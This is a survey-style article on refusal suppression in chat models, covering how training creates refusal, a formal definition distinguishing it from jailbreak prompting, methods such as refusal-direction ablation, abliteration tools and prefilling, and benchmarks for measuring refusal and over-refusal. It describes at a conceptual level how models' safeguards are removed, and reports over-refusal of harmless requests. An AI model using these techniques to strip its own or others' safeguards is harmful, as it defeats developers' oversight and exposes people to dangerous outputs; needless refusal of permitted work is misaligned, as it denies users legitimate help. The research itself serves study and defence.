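# Refusal suppression in aligned language models: what it covers and how it differs from jailbreak prompting

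## How chat models come to refuse

Refusal suppression is the study of changes to a language model that make it refuse fewer requests. It concerns chat models, which are language models trained to answer requests in conversation, such as ChatGPT, Claude, and the downloadable Llama and Qwen models. Nearly all of them refuse to help with serious crimes, and most occasionally refuse harmless requests too. Researchers suppress refusal to learn how it works inside the model, to correct mistaken refusals, and to test how robust a developer's safety training is. This work relies on some knowledge of how training produces refusal and where refusal arises in the model's computation.

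### From text predictor to chat model

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of writing, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, whose training the Allen Institute for AI has published in full. Pretraining produces a base model, which has a broad command of language and facts but no settled role. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions.

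Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, usually through supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training (*When Data is the Algorithm*, 2025). For supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with good responses and trains the model to reproduce those responses token by token. Some of the requests are harmful and are paired with refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a refusal into a short, often formulaic statement that the model will not comply and a rationale stating what is wrong with that particular request. The formula recurs across examples on different subjects, which helps explain why refusals from one model so often open with the same few words.

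Preference training works from comparisons. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge which of two responses is better, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements as a score, and the developer then trains the chat model to produce high-scoring responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a penalty usually keeps the model near its starting point. For a request *x* and a response *y*, training pushes up the average of

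$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where *r* is the score, π the model in training, π_ref a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and β the weight of the penalty. If people rate a refusal above a working answer for some sort of request, *r* is higher for the refusal, and probability moves towards it. OpenAI's InstructGPT used this sequence in 2022, and people preferred its answers to those of much larger base models.

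Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. The developer supplies pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the other. To teach refusal, the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one is the answer the model would otherwise have given. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares human-written refusals with refusals the model itself produced when its system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) called for them, and adopts the model's own as the chosen responses.

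Refusal takes up a small part of this training. For Olmo's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, safety datasets supply about 90,000 of the 2.27 million supervised examples, or 4%, and about 11,900 of the 200,000 preference prompts. The model's overall safety score was 65.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 after a last round of reinforcement learning, so most of the final score was in place after the first stage. The responses to the safety prompts in that stage came from DeepSeek R1, another developer's model, so one model's way of refusing can pass to another.

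According to *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), training a model only to refuse tends to weaken its general ability and cause over-refusal, where it refuses harmless requests. Developers therefore also train on ordinary requests with ordinary answers. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which turned three base models into chat models by several methods on the same data, used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset.

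### Refusal before post-training

Base models already refuse some harmful requests, and post-training makes them refuse more often. Much later work on refusal suppression builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which described refusal as a behaviour that only fine-tuning develops. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Base LLMs refuse too* by giving 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of these requests and the chat versions refused 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests. Using a different set of harmful requests, Yu and colleagues measured refusal rates of 48%, 35% and 16% in the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

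It is not settled why base models refuse harmful requests. One possible cause is that ChatGPT transcripts have spread across the web and into newer training data. Another is that some developers filter unsafe text out of the pretraining corpus or add synthetic instructions to it. But LLaMA 1 7B, whose web text all predates ChatGPT, still refused about half of the harmful requests, so leaked transcripts cannot fully explain the behaviour. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version moralised at length, and fine-tuning seems to have changed its internal mechanism more than it did in the two newer models. Kissane and colleagues also warn that small edits to the prompt change a base model's output a lot, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

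Some developers now deliberately build refusal into pretraining. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), researchers took web pages that a classifier had rated seriously harmful and rewrote them as dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. Timing may also matter. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports an experiment in which one copy of a model finished pretraining on general web text and another on safety text, before both went through identical post-training. Preference training on general data weakened refusal in both copies, but less in the one trained on safety text.

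### One request, followed through the model

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, use a harmless request with an alarming verb in it: how to kill the lights in a room. When such a request enters a model, the model cuts it into tokens and replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives and passes on the sum. With $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token *i* as it enters layer *l*, Arditi and colleagues write the two additions inside a layer as

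$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big),\qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The first addition comes from attention, which draws on the vectors of the current token and all earlier ones. The second comes from a small network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that processes each token's vector separately. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks the first token of the reply. It then appends that token to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

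As a made-up example, suppose a model has two layers and vectors with two entries, and its reply can begin only with the token "Sure" or "Sorry". In the final vector, the first entry is the score for "Sure" and the second is the score for "Sorry". The last token before the reply has the initial vector (0.2, 0.1). Layer one adds (0.5, 0.3), giving (0.7, 0.4). Layer two adds (1.6, −0.2), giving (2.3, 0.2), which makes "Sure" about 89% likely. If layer two had added (−0.2, 1.6) instead, the result would have been (0.5, 2.0), making "Sorry" about 82% likely. Changing that one added vector turns a likely answer into a likely refusal of the same prompt. Real models spread this information over many entries, so researchers look for directions in activation space, including a refusal direction, along which refused and answered requests differ.

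### Between the request and the reply

Software wraps each request to a chat model in a template, whose markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A few template tokens therefore always sit between the last word of the request and the first word of the reply. They have no meaning of their own, but attention lets each of them draw on the whole request, and the model computes the first token of its reply from the last of them. A reply that begins with an apology usually goes on to refuse, so in a model that answers immediately, whether it refuses depends largely on the activations at these few positions.

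Zhao and colleagues tested how much the markers matter by leaving them out. Refusal rates on a set of harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B, from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 7B, and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B. They then compared activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the template. At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused grouped with other harmless requests at the first position and with refused requests at the second. Over-refusal can therefore occur even when the model's activations mark the request as harmless. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, also measure activations at the token just before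 the reply, which they treat as the model's decision state.

Reasoning models complicate this because they write out a chain of thought before replying. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four such models 1,946 prompts, generated five chains of thought for each prompt and sampled five replies from each chain. Replies that shared a chain agreed far more than replies that shared only a prompt, so the prompt alone often didn't determine whether the model refused. On the prompts where the chain mattered most, the first sentence of the chain often determined whether a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs) would refuse. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually over the chain. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B by deliberative alignment, in which a model first learns to recall and reason over written safety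 rules in its chain of thought, and a judge model then rewards it for safe results.

### Kinds of refusal

Chat models refuse requests for reasons other than harm, too. von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, sorted refusals in public training data into 16 categories under two headings, things a model should not do and things it cannot do. Joad and colleagues use four broader groups, which include refusals made in error.

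| Kind | Reason for declining | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and policy | The answer could do harm or break a rule | A request for a stranger's home address |
| Lack of capability | The model has no means of doing the task | A request for a picture, sent to a model that produces only text |
| Missing information | The request leaves out something essential | A request to fix a program, without the program |
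| Error (over-refusal) | No good reason | A request for a diaper advertisement |

The last example comes from *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which reports that a model called SafeLM refused the advertisement request on the ground that it would not help with anything about children's products. The groups can overlap. A text-only model asked for a gory picture can decline because it cannot produce images or because the content is gory. Von Recum and colleagues gave up trying to find mutually exclusive categories.

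The reason a model gives for refusing is weak evidence of what caused the refusal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and got non-compliant replies in 77% of cases. Of those replies, 70% appealed to ethics or law, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the developer's rules and 1% claimed the model was unable to help. The style of refusal varied by model. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%. These figures describe how refusals are worded, not whether differently worded refusals share a mechanism.

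### Refusals and filters

Some requests fail without the chat model refusing anything. Providers often run a separate filter that checks the request, the reply, or both. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model fine-tuned for this job. *WildGuard* (2024) describes another, built on Mistral-7B, which labels whether a request is harmful, whether the reply to it is harmful, and whether that reply is a refusal. In their experiment, Li and colleagues received an error message for 2% of the prompts, indicating that a filter had blocked them. They left those cases out of their analysis of refusals because the model had not produced the reply.

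Refusal suppression that changes a chat model's activations doesn't affect a separate filter, which has its own weights, so the filter may still block content that the chat model no longer refuses. A filter can also be used in training a chat model, however. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which covers a guard model for the Qwen family, describes a reinforcement-learning experiment to make a small Qwen model safer. The experiment tracked the model's refusal rate alongside its safety, a sensible precaution since a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe.

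### Weights and chat windows

How a user can respond to a refusal depends on their access to the model. Through a chat window or an API, users can do little besides rephrase the request, because they only send and receive text. The provider keeps the weights, wraps the request in the chat template, usually adds a system prompt, runs any filters it chooses, and can retrain or withdraw the model at any time.

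Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Whoever runs it can record the activations at every token and layer, add to or subtract from them during computation, switch off single components, and save altered weights as a new model. They can also leave out safeguards such as an external filter or, as Arditi and colleagues observe, the system prompt. Research on refusal suppression relies on this kind of access. Arditi and colleagues, for example, studied 13 open-weight chat models of up to 72 billion parameters.

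Ettinger and colleagues also distinguish open-weight releases from fully open ones such as Olmo 3, which add the training data and the intermediate versions of the model. With these, a researcher can follow how refusal develops from one stage of training to the next, instead of seeing only the result in the final weights. Both kinds of release are hard to undo, because a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

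## What counts as refusal suppression

Since 2023, researchers have used "refusal suppression" for a way of wording prompts, for changes made to a model, and for parts of a model that lower refusal on their own. All three uses are current, and no standard definition covers them.

### Three uses of one phrase

The term "refusal suppression" began as the name of a prompting tactic. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, studied why GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 still answered some harmful requests after extensive safety training. They used the term for a family of attacks whose instructions tell the model not to use the usual phrases of a refusal. When they inverted the instructions to encourage apologies, the attack produced no harmful answers. They define a jailbreak attack as replacing a prompt *P* with a modified prompt *P′*, sent to a model that the attacker can reach only through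 a chat interface, so refusal suppression in their sense is one kind of jailbreak.

Security taxonomies still use this meaning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists refusal suppression alongside role-play in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which classifies jailbreak techniques to help detect them, groups it with attacks that make a model's goals conflict with each other.

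By late 2025, "refusal suppression" also referred to changing the model. In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) find several directions in activation space that are linked to refusal and remove them while the model runs. They compare their method with other "refusal suppression methods", all of which remove directions, and separately with "jailbreak algorithms", which search for text that makes the model answer. In 2023 the term meant a kind of jailbreak, but this paper treats refusal suppression as an alternative to jailbreaking. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) also uses the newer meaning and specifies that its test prompts contain no jailbreak text.

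In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) apply the phrase to components already inside the model. Each attention step in a transformer consists of many units called heads. In reasoning models with weak safety training, a few of these heads push activations away from refusal just before the reply begins, and Yin and colleagues call them "refusal suppression heads". Switching them off makes the model refuse more, which is the opposite of what Piras and colleagues mean by refusal suppression.

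WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, uses multiple-choice questions, and evaluators usually tell the model to answer with a single letter. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that this instruction cut an estimate of Llama-3.1-8B's refusal probability from about 0.5 to about 0.05 on questions the model mostly refused. The instruction is a routine part of the test, and no attacker is involved. Switching off the attention heads that drive the choice of letter restored a little of the refusal.

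The meaning of "jailbreak" is just as unsettled. NIST reserves the word for prompting attacks, while *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) and *Refusal Tokens* (2024) also count fine-tuning. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu et al., 2025) extends it to any manipulation of a model's inputs or internals. Neither term can therefore be defined by contrast with the other. NIST's entry on refusal suppression has official standing but describes only the prompting tactic, so work on the model itself needs a separate definition.

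### A definition with the prompt held fixed

The nearest thing to a published definition comes from Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models*. They state a "refusal-suppression problem":

$$\min_{\Psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{Y}(\Psi f,t)\big]$$

Here *f* is the original model and Ψ is any change to its weights or activations, so Ψ*f* is the changed model. The prompts *t* come from a collection 𝒟 that the original model was trained to refuse. The score 𝒴 is 0 if the model fulfils the request and 1 if it refuses or produces a broken reply. The task is to find the change that gives the lowest average score while keeping the prompts the same.

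This formula has no term for prompts outside 𝒟, so a change that made the model answer every refused request but also ruined its arithmetic could still reach the minimum. To account for other prompts, Hinkley and Najafirad (2026), in *Residual Paving*, measure the change on three sets: an edit set, where the model should stop refusing, and two sets where it should behave as before, one of harmless requests and one of harmful requests outside the edit set.

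Combining the two gives a general definition. Let *M* be the original model, *M′* the changed one, and *x* the whole input. Write *M*(*y* | *x*) for the probability that *M* replies to *x* with *y*, and let *u*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if *y* refuses the request in *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The model's probability of refusing is then

$$R_M(x)=\sum_{y} M(y\mid x)\,u(x,y)$$

For a target set of prompts *T*, the change from *M* to *M′* suppresses refusal on *T* if the average fall in that probability is above zero:

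$$\Delta_T=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\big[R_M(x)-R_{M'}(x)\big]>0$$

Preservation concerns a second set, *K*, of prompts outside *T*:

$$D_K=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{x\in K} d\big(M(\cdot\mid x),\,M'(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where |*T*| and |*K*| are the numbers of prompts in the two sets and *d* is some measure of how far the two models' replies to the same prompt differ. A small *D* means that the change left other behaviour mostly alone. The definition requires researchers to measure *D* but sets no limit on it, since a crude edit that damages the model still suppresses refusal.

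Suppose a hospital runs an open-weight model that refuses 80% of a set of questions about drug doses. An engineer edits the model, and it now refuses 10% of them, so Δ is 0.70. The engineer also tests requests for help with building weapons, where refusals have fallen from 95% to 70%. A reported drop in refusal means little unless the researcher names the target set *T*. Here, the 25-point fall is damage if *T* contains only the dose questions, but success if *T* also includes the weapons requests.

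The choice of *d* matters too. It can be the change in refusal rate or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models' next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Hinkley and Najafirad convert this divergence into a preservation score, with 100% meaning no change, and also report refusal rates. In their main test, preservation on the harmful requests outside the edit set was 87%, but the refusal rate on those requests fell by 16 points, so both figures are needed to describe the change.

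The score that Piras and colleagues use counts a broken reply as a failure, but *R* doesn't. A model that answers everything with gibberish never refuses, so its Δ is as large as possible. Young (2026) warns in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that an edited model may avoid refusal phrases without complying, or comply with useless output. Evidence that refusal has fallen therefore needs a separate check on the answers.

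In the same notation, Wei and colleagues define their attack by comparing *R* for the prompt *P* with *R* for *P′*, using the same *M*. A jailbreak prompt also alters activations, but it does so by changing the text, whereas refusal suppression changes how the model processes the same text.

Whether an attack is computed separately for each prompt doesn't always distinguish jailbreak prompting from refusal suppression. It does for the methods in the 2025 paper by Piras and colleagues, where the jailbreak algorithms optimise text for each harmful prompt, while one set of directions serves for all prompts. But NIST describes attack texts that work across many requests, and one method in the 2026 paper by Piras and colleagues computes a new change to the activations from each prompt. That method still counts as refusal suppression, because *M′* can be the original model together with a fixed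 rule for adjusting its activations.

### Four families, two questions

Work on refusal suppression falls into four lines: removing a refusal direction, reducing over-refusal, editing which requests a model refuses, and intervening on sparse components, meaning a few attention heads, neurons or other features. Direction removal and sparse-component work are named for what changes inside the model to turn *M* into *M′*, while the other two are named for the requests they target, which is *T* in the definition.

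A study can count as both over-refusal work and work on refusal directions. *EmoRSS* (2026) aims to reduce over-refusal triggered by emotional wording by steering activations within a refusal subspace, a region spanned by several directions. The method is meant for harmless requests, but stronger steering away from refusal also made the model comply with harmful requests more often.

Young sorts methods by what they assume about how a model represents refusal. Some remove a single direction, some remove several, some optimise weights without assuming any direction, and some look for refusal in a transformed version of activation space. This scheme makes fine distinctions on the second question but none on the first, since all of these methods target refusals of harmful requests in general. The table below crosses the two questions, with one study in each filled cell.

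| Requests targeted | Direction or subspace | Sparse components | Trained or optimised update |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that the model refuses | Arditi and colleagues | Weight study cited by Young | Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, tested by Young |
| Harmless requests only | *EmoRSS* | – | – |
| A designated set | Yadav and colleagues | – | Hinkley and Najafirad |

The weight study located the weights critical to safety in about 3% of a model's parameters, separate from those that support its general usefulness. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation optimises chosen weight matrices to move their outputs for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones, while keeping their outputs for harmless requests unchanged. Yadav and colleagues target political requests by erasing the concept of politics from activations. Hinkley and Najafirad train small networks that add to the residual stream, along with a router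 that turns them on or off depending on the prompt.

The definition allows for studies that would fill the empty cells. For instance, a researcher could look for attention heads that matter only when a model wrongly refuses a harmless request.

The definition covers both generic refusal suppression, where *T* is large, and selective editing, where *T* is small. Hinkley and Najafirad seem to use the term only for a general drop in refusal when they contrast their own selective editing with "generic refusal suppression". Selective editing depends more on *D* because *K* includes requests that the model should still refuse, and these may produce activations much like those of the targets. If *T* contains everything the model refuses, *K* contains only prompts it already answers.

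### Fine-tuned and helpful-only models

Fine-tuning that weakens refusal fits the definition because it reduces refusal by changing the model's weights while leaving the prompts unchanged. Piras and colleagues name fine-tuning as one possible form of Ψ. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, for example, researchers took models aligned to refuse questions on certain subjects, such as mathematics, and fine-tuned them on ordinary questions and answers until they responded again.

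Even so, the literature usually treats fine-tuning separately. Young defines abliteration, practitioners' term for editing refusal out of a model's weights, as a technique that needs no fine-tuning. It uses a few hundred contrasting prompts, whereas earlier attacks trained the model on harmful data. The separation makes sense when comparing methods and the resources they need, but both approaches are forms of refusal suppression. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation falls between them because it optimises weights against an objective without training the model from end to end.

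The definition doesn't mention intent either. Yadav and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on benign data weakened a model's safety behaviour. If the model refused less as a result, that counts as refusal suppression, whether or not anyone intended it.

Developers also make "helpful-only" models for their own tests. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with that model in 2026, describes an earlier snapshot of the model "with harmlessness safeguards removed". Anthropic used it in tests of biological and chemical risk because refusals would have made the model look less capable than it was. The snapshot still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. The remaining refusals are unsurprising, since base models refuse some harmful requests before any post-training.

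A helpful-only model counts as a case of refusal suppression if its developer trained a model to refuse and then reversed that training, because the result is an *M′* derived from an *M*. If the developer instead left out the safety data, there was no refusal training to undo, and the released model is the one with safety training added. The two models would still refuse at different rates, but the difference would measure the effect of safety training.

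### System prompts and prewritten openings

Changing the system prompt is not refusal suppression, because it is part of the input *x*. This is true even though users often can't see it and might mistake a new one for a new model, and even though changing it can have a large effect. In the multiple-choice experiment, the instruction to answer with a letter lowered refusal no matter which turn of the conversation the researchers put it in.

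Researchers disagree about whether changing the system prompt is a jailbreak. Wei and colleagues did not let their attackers change it, while *The Jailbreak Tax* uses an altered system prompt as its simplest jailbreak. Tests of refusal suppression must therefore use the same system prompt before and after an intervention. In their 2025 tests, Piras and colleagues ran each model with its default system prompt and standard template. The template must also stay the same, because Zhao and colleagues found that leaving out its markers lowers refusal by itself.

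Anyone running an open-weight model can also prefill the reply by writing its first few words and having the model continue from there. This takes more control than typing into a chat window, and the added words sit in the assistant's turn. But prefilling is still a change to *x*, because the model processes those words as text, just like the request, and its weights and the way it computes activations stay the same. Prefilling also doesn't fully determine the outcome. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), 41 harmful prompts were refused and 29 were answered with one weakened opening.

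*Refusal Tokens* trains a model with a special token that controls refusal, which changes *M*. Whoever runs the model can then set that token at the start of the reply, which changes only *x*, much as prefilling does. If the trained model refuses less than the original on identical inputs, the training suppressed refusal. If refusals fall only when someone switches the token, the input caused the drop, although the training made that input effective.

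### Political censorship and partial answers

Some models decline political questions that pose no obvious danger. Yadav and colleagues treat this censorship as the subset of refusals tied to the political sensitivity of the request. In one of their examples, Qwen 2.5 32B refused to explain how to undermine the "One China" principle at international forums, but answered a parallel question about France challenging the authority of the EU. Changing the model's weights or activations so that it also answered the question about China would be refusal suppression with political requests as *T*.

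Their study examines both sides of the definition. To change the model's internal processing, they apply a concept-erasure method called LEACE. They fit it on 150 political prompts and 150 that are harmful but not political, so that a linear classifier can no longer tell the two groups apart from the activations. The aim is to remove the political content of a prompt while leaving any harmful content in place. To change the input, they replace each prompt with a question asking whether the model can discuss the topics involved. They then calculate

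$$S=1-\frac{R_c}{R_r}$$

where *R_r* is the refusal rate on the original prompts and *R_c* the rate on the rewritten ones. If a model refused 40% of the originals and 10% of the rewritten versions, *S* would be 0.75. Erasing the concept is a candidate for refusal suppression, whereas *S* compares an unchanged model's responses to different text.

Censorship can also occur without refusal. A model may answer a question about a historical event but omit or distort the important part. Correcting such an answer may be worthwhile, but it doesn't count as refusal suppression because the model didn't refuse. Yadav and colleagues also exclude these softer forms of censorship from their study.

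Partial answers are harder to classify, because they raise the question of what *u* should count as a refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Each reply *i* to a safety-related prompt earns the reward

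$$r_i=h_i\,s_i$$

where *h* scores helpfulness and *s* scores safety, both from 0 to 1. With made-up scores, a bare refusal might be fully safe but unhelpful (*h* = 0.2, *s* = 1) and earn 0.2. A careful general answer (0.7 and 1) would earn 0.7, and a dangerous full answer (1 and 0) would earn nothing. The training rewards safe help, so a refusal scores well only if it is useful.

This training can lower refusal on requests that the earlier policy refused outright. For example, the newer policy allows a broad overview of the tactics car thieves use. The training can also make a model more restrictive. OpenAI's older o3 gave full technical instructions in response to a neutrally worded question about igniting fireworks, whereas GPT-5 declined to give the details and offered general guidance. In OpenAI's controlled experiment, two models differed only in their safety training, and neither was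 an edited version of the other, so the definition applies to neither. It would apply if a developer retrained a finished model in this way, and then only on requests where refusals fell.

Partial answers can be scored in different ways. For Yadav and colleagues, a partial refusal is a reply that voices disapproval and then gives the answer anyway. OpenAI's general answers help without disapproval but leave something out. A researcher who sets *u* to 1 only for complete refusals will record a fall in refusals when a model starts giving either kind of reply, while one who also counts partial refusals may record no change. Reporting partial replies as a separate category makes this scoring choice visible, whereas a single rate would hide it.

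A model can refuse less without giving more harmful answers. Hinkley and Najafirad train their model to answer requests in the edit set with safe reframings, and they score usable help with something harmful as a failure. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers activations so that the model explains its refusals and suggests constructive alternatives, while still refusing the same requests. Because the method is meant to leave *R* unchanged, it changes the style of refusal and does not count as refusal suppression.

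## How refusal and its suppression are measured

To apply this definition, a researcher needs a set of prompts, a rule *u* for recognising refusals, and a measure *d* of how much other behaviour has changed. The choice of rule can greatly change the measured refusal rate. Young cites one practitioner's comparison in which a search for stock phrases found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts, while a language model acting as judge found more than 33.

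### Test prompts

Researchers take most of the harmful requests from public benchmarks. HarmBench and JailbreakBench are collections for comparing attacks on chat models, and *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) added another collection and a method for scoring replies. Researchers often combine them. To test edited models, Young used 159 prompts from HarmBench, 100 from JailbreakBench, 313 from StrongREJECT and 400 from other sources, half of them requests for malicious code.

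A refusal rate depends on the mix of subjects in the test. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) examined ten earlier datasets and found more than three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. Its own benchmark has ten requests in each of 44 categories. Some categories count as harmful only under certain policies. For example, most of the 56 models tested gave legal advice, while Gemini-1.5-Flash refused every such request. Developers would therefore disagree about whether an edit that lowers refusal on legal questions is damage or an improvement.

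Test prompts can also overlap with the prompts researchers use to make the edit. Young found that 44 of the 972 harmful test prompts matched, exactly or nearly, a prompt in the dataset used to make the edits. These included 17 of the 100 JailbreakBench prompts. Young therefore reports results with and without the matching prompts.

Tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that look harmful. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 of these, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, and 200 unsafe requests for contrast. The paper attributes over-refusal to lexical overfitting, where models react too strongly to certain words regardless of what the request means. *OR-Bench* (2024) counts a refusal as over-refusal whenever a safe and plausible answer was possible. It uses an automated pipeline to generate about 80,000 test prompts. It discusses the borderline case of a shopkeeper who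 asks about common shoplifting methods to look out for them. A shoplifter could ask the same thing, so the line between harmless and harmful requests is partly a matter of judgement.

Some studies choose prompts by how the unedited model responded to them. Joad and colleagues built a test of 200 prompts in four equal groups: harmful requests the model refused, harmful requests it answered, harmless requests it refused, and harmless requests it answered. The unedited model therefore refuses exactly half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. Both rates have room to rise or fall, but they aren't comparable with rates from a whole benchmark.

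### Three ways to recognise a refusal

The simplest method searches each reply for stock phrases, such as an apology followed by a statement that the model cannot help. This takes very little compute, so automated tools rely on it. Heretic, an open-source program that removes refusal from open-weight models, tries many edits and scores each one by looking for 33 phrases in the first 100 tokens of the replies.

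Phrase matching misses refusals that are worded unusually, and it wrongly counts answers with disclaimers as refusals. Young compared it with WildGuard, the trained classifier, on replies from 42 edited models. Over the full replies, phrase matching gave a refusal rate 8.4 percentage points higher than WildGuard's. The excess came from long answers that reached the 512-token limit, where the gap was 17.7 points. The extra matches were mostly safety warnings late in answers that WildGuard had classed as compliant. In replies that ended before the limit, phrase matching gave a rate 1.2 points lower. For eight edited models that other people had published, the refusal rate was 22.9% by phrase matching and 6.4% by WildGuard.

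Reading only the first 100 tokens, as Heretic does, almost eliminated the average gap between the two methods. They still differed by 7 points on a typical model, but the differences went in both directions and so mostly cancelled out in the average.

A trained classifier can label a reply based on both the request and the reply, and a language model judge can do the same by following written instructions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, used GPT-4o with a prompt from *OR-Bench* to sort replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which suggest alternatives without answering. They counted both kinds of refusal. A judge's instructions are easy to change to fit a different definition of refusal, whereas a classifier's definition comes from its training data.

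A judge model's own safety training can keep it from giving a verdict. Maskey and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels with Claude Sonnet 5, which failed to return some judgements for safety reasons. The two models agreed on 95.2% of the rest. When Xie and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to reason step by step before judging, it often reacted to the unsafe request and declined to give a verdict.

Fine-tuning the judge fixes this. Xie and colleagues trained several models as judges on 2,640 replies that people had labelled. Even those with 7 or 8 billion parameters then slightly outperformed GPT-4o. A small judge scored the whole benchmark in about 10 seconds, compared with over four minutes for GPT-4o.

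### Agreement with people

The percentage of replies on which a detector and a person agree can be misleading. Suppose an edited model refuses 5 of 100 requests. A useless detector that never reports a refusal agrees with a person on the other 95. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the form that von Recum and colleagues give,

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. The useless detector has a $P_o$ of 0.95 and a $P_e$ of 0.95, so its kappa is 0.

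*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), a study of how compressing a model's working memory affects refusal, compares WildGuard with Llama Guard 3 on 200 replies. Both classifiers labelled 128 replies as refused and 58 as complied, and they disagreed on 14, seven in each direction. Observed agreement is therefore 186/200, or 0.93. Each classifier labelled 135 replies as refused and 65 as complied, so chance agreement is 0.675² + 0.325², or about 0.561. Kappa is (0.93 − 0.561)/(1 − 0.561), or 0.84. The two classifiers are consistent with each other, but they could share mistakes. The comparison also counts every reply that Llama Guard 3 labelled safe as a refusal, which would be wrong if the model gave a safe answer instead of refusing.

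Agreement with human labels is the more important test. Young cites kappas of 0.37 for phrase matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for fine-tuned judges. The figures come from Xie and colleagues, who labelled 7,040 replies by hand and kept 4,400 for testing. Joad and colleagues later ran a similar check on replies to XSTest and found much better agreement.

| Detector | κ on 4,400 replies, half to altered prompts | κ on 401 replies to XSTest |
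|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| WildGuard | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 0.79 | – |
| Fine-tuned judges, 7–8 billion parameters | 0.81 | – |

Phrase matching detects refusing phrases, whereas Xie and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it gives no substantial help with the unsafe request. By their definition, gibberish is a refusal, and so is a reply that merely repeats the request in another language. Phrase matching misses both because they contain no refusing phrase. Half of the test replies were to requests that the researchers had reworded, translated or encoded, which made such cases more common. The fine-tuned judges also had an advantage because they had been trained on the same researchers' labels, which followed this definition.

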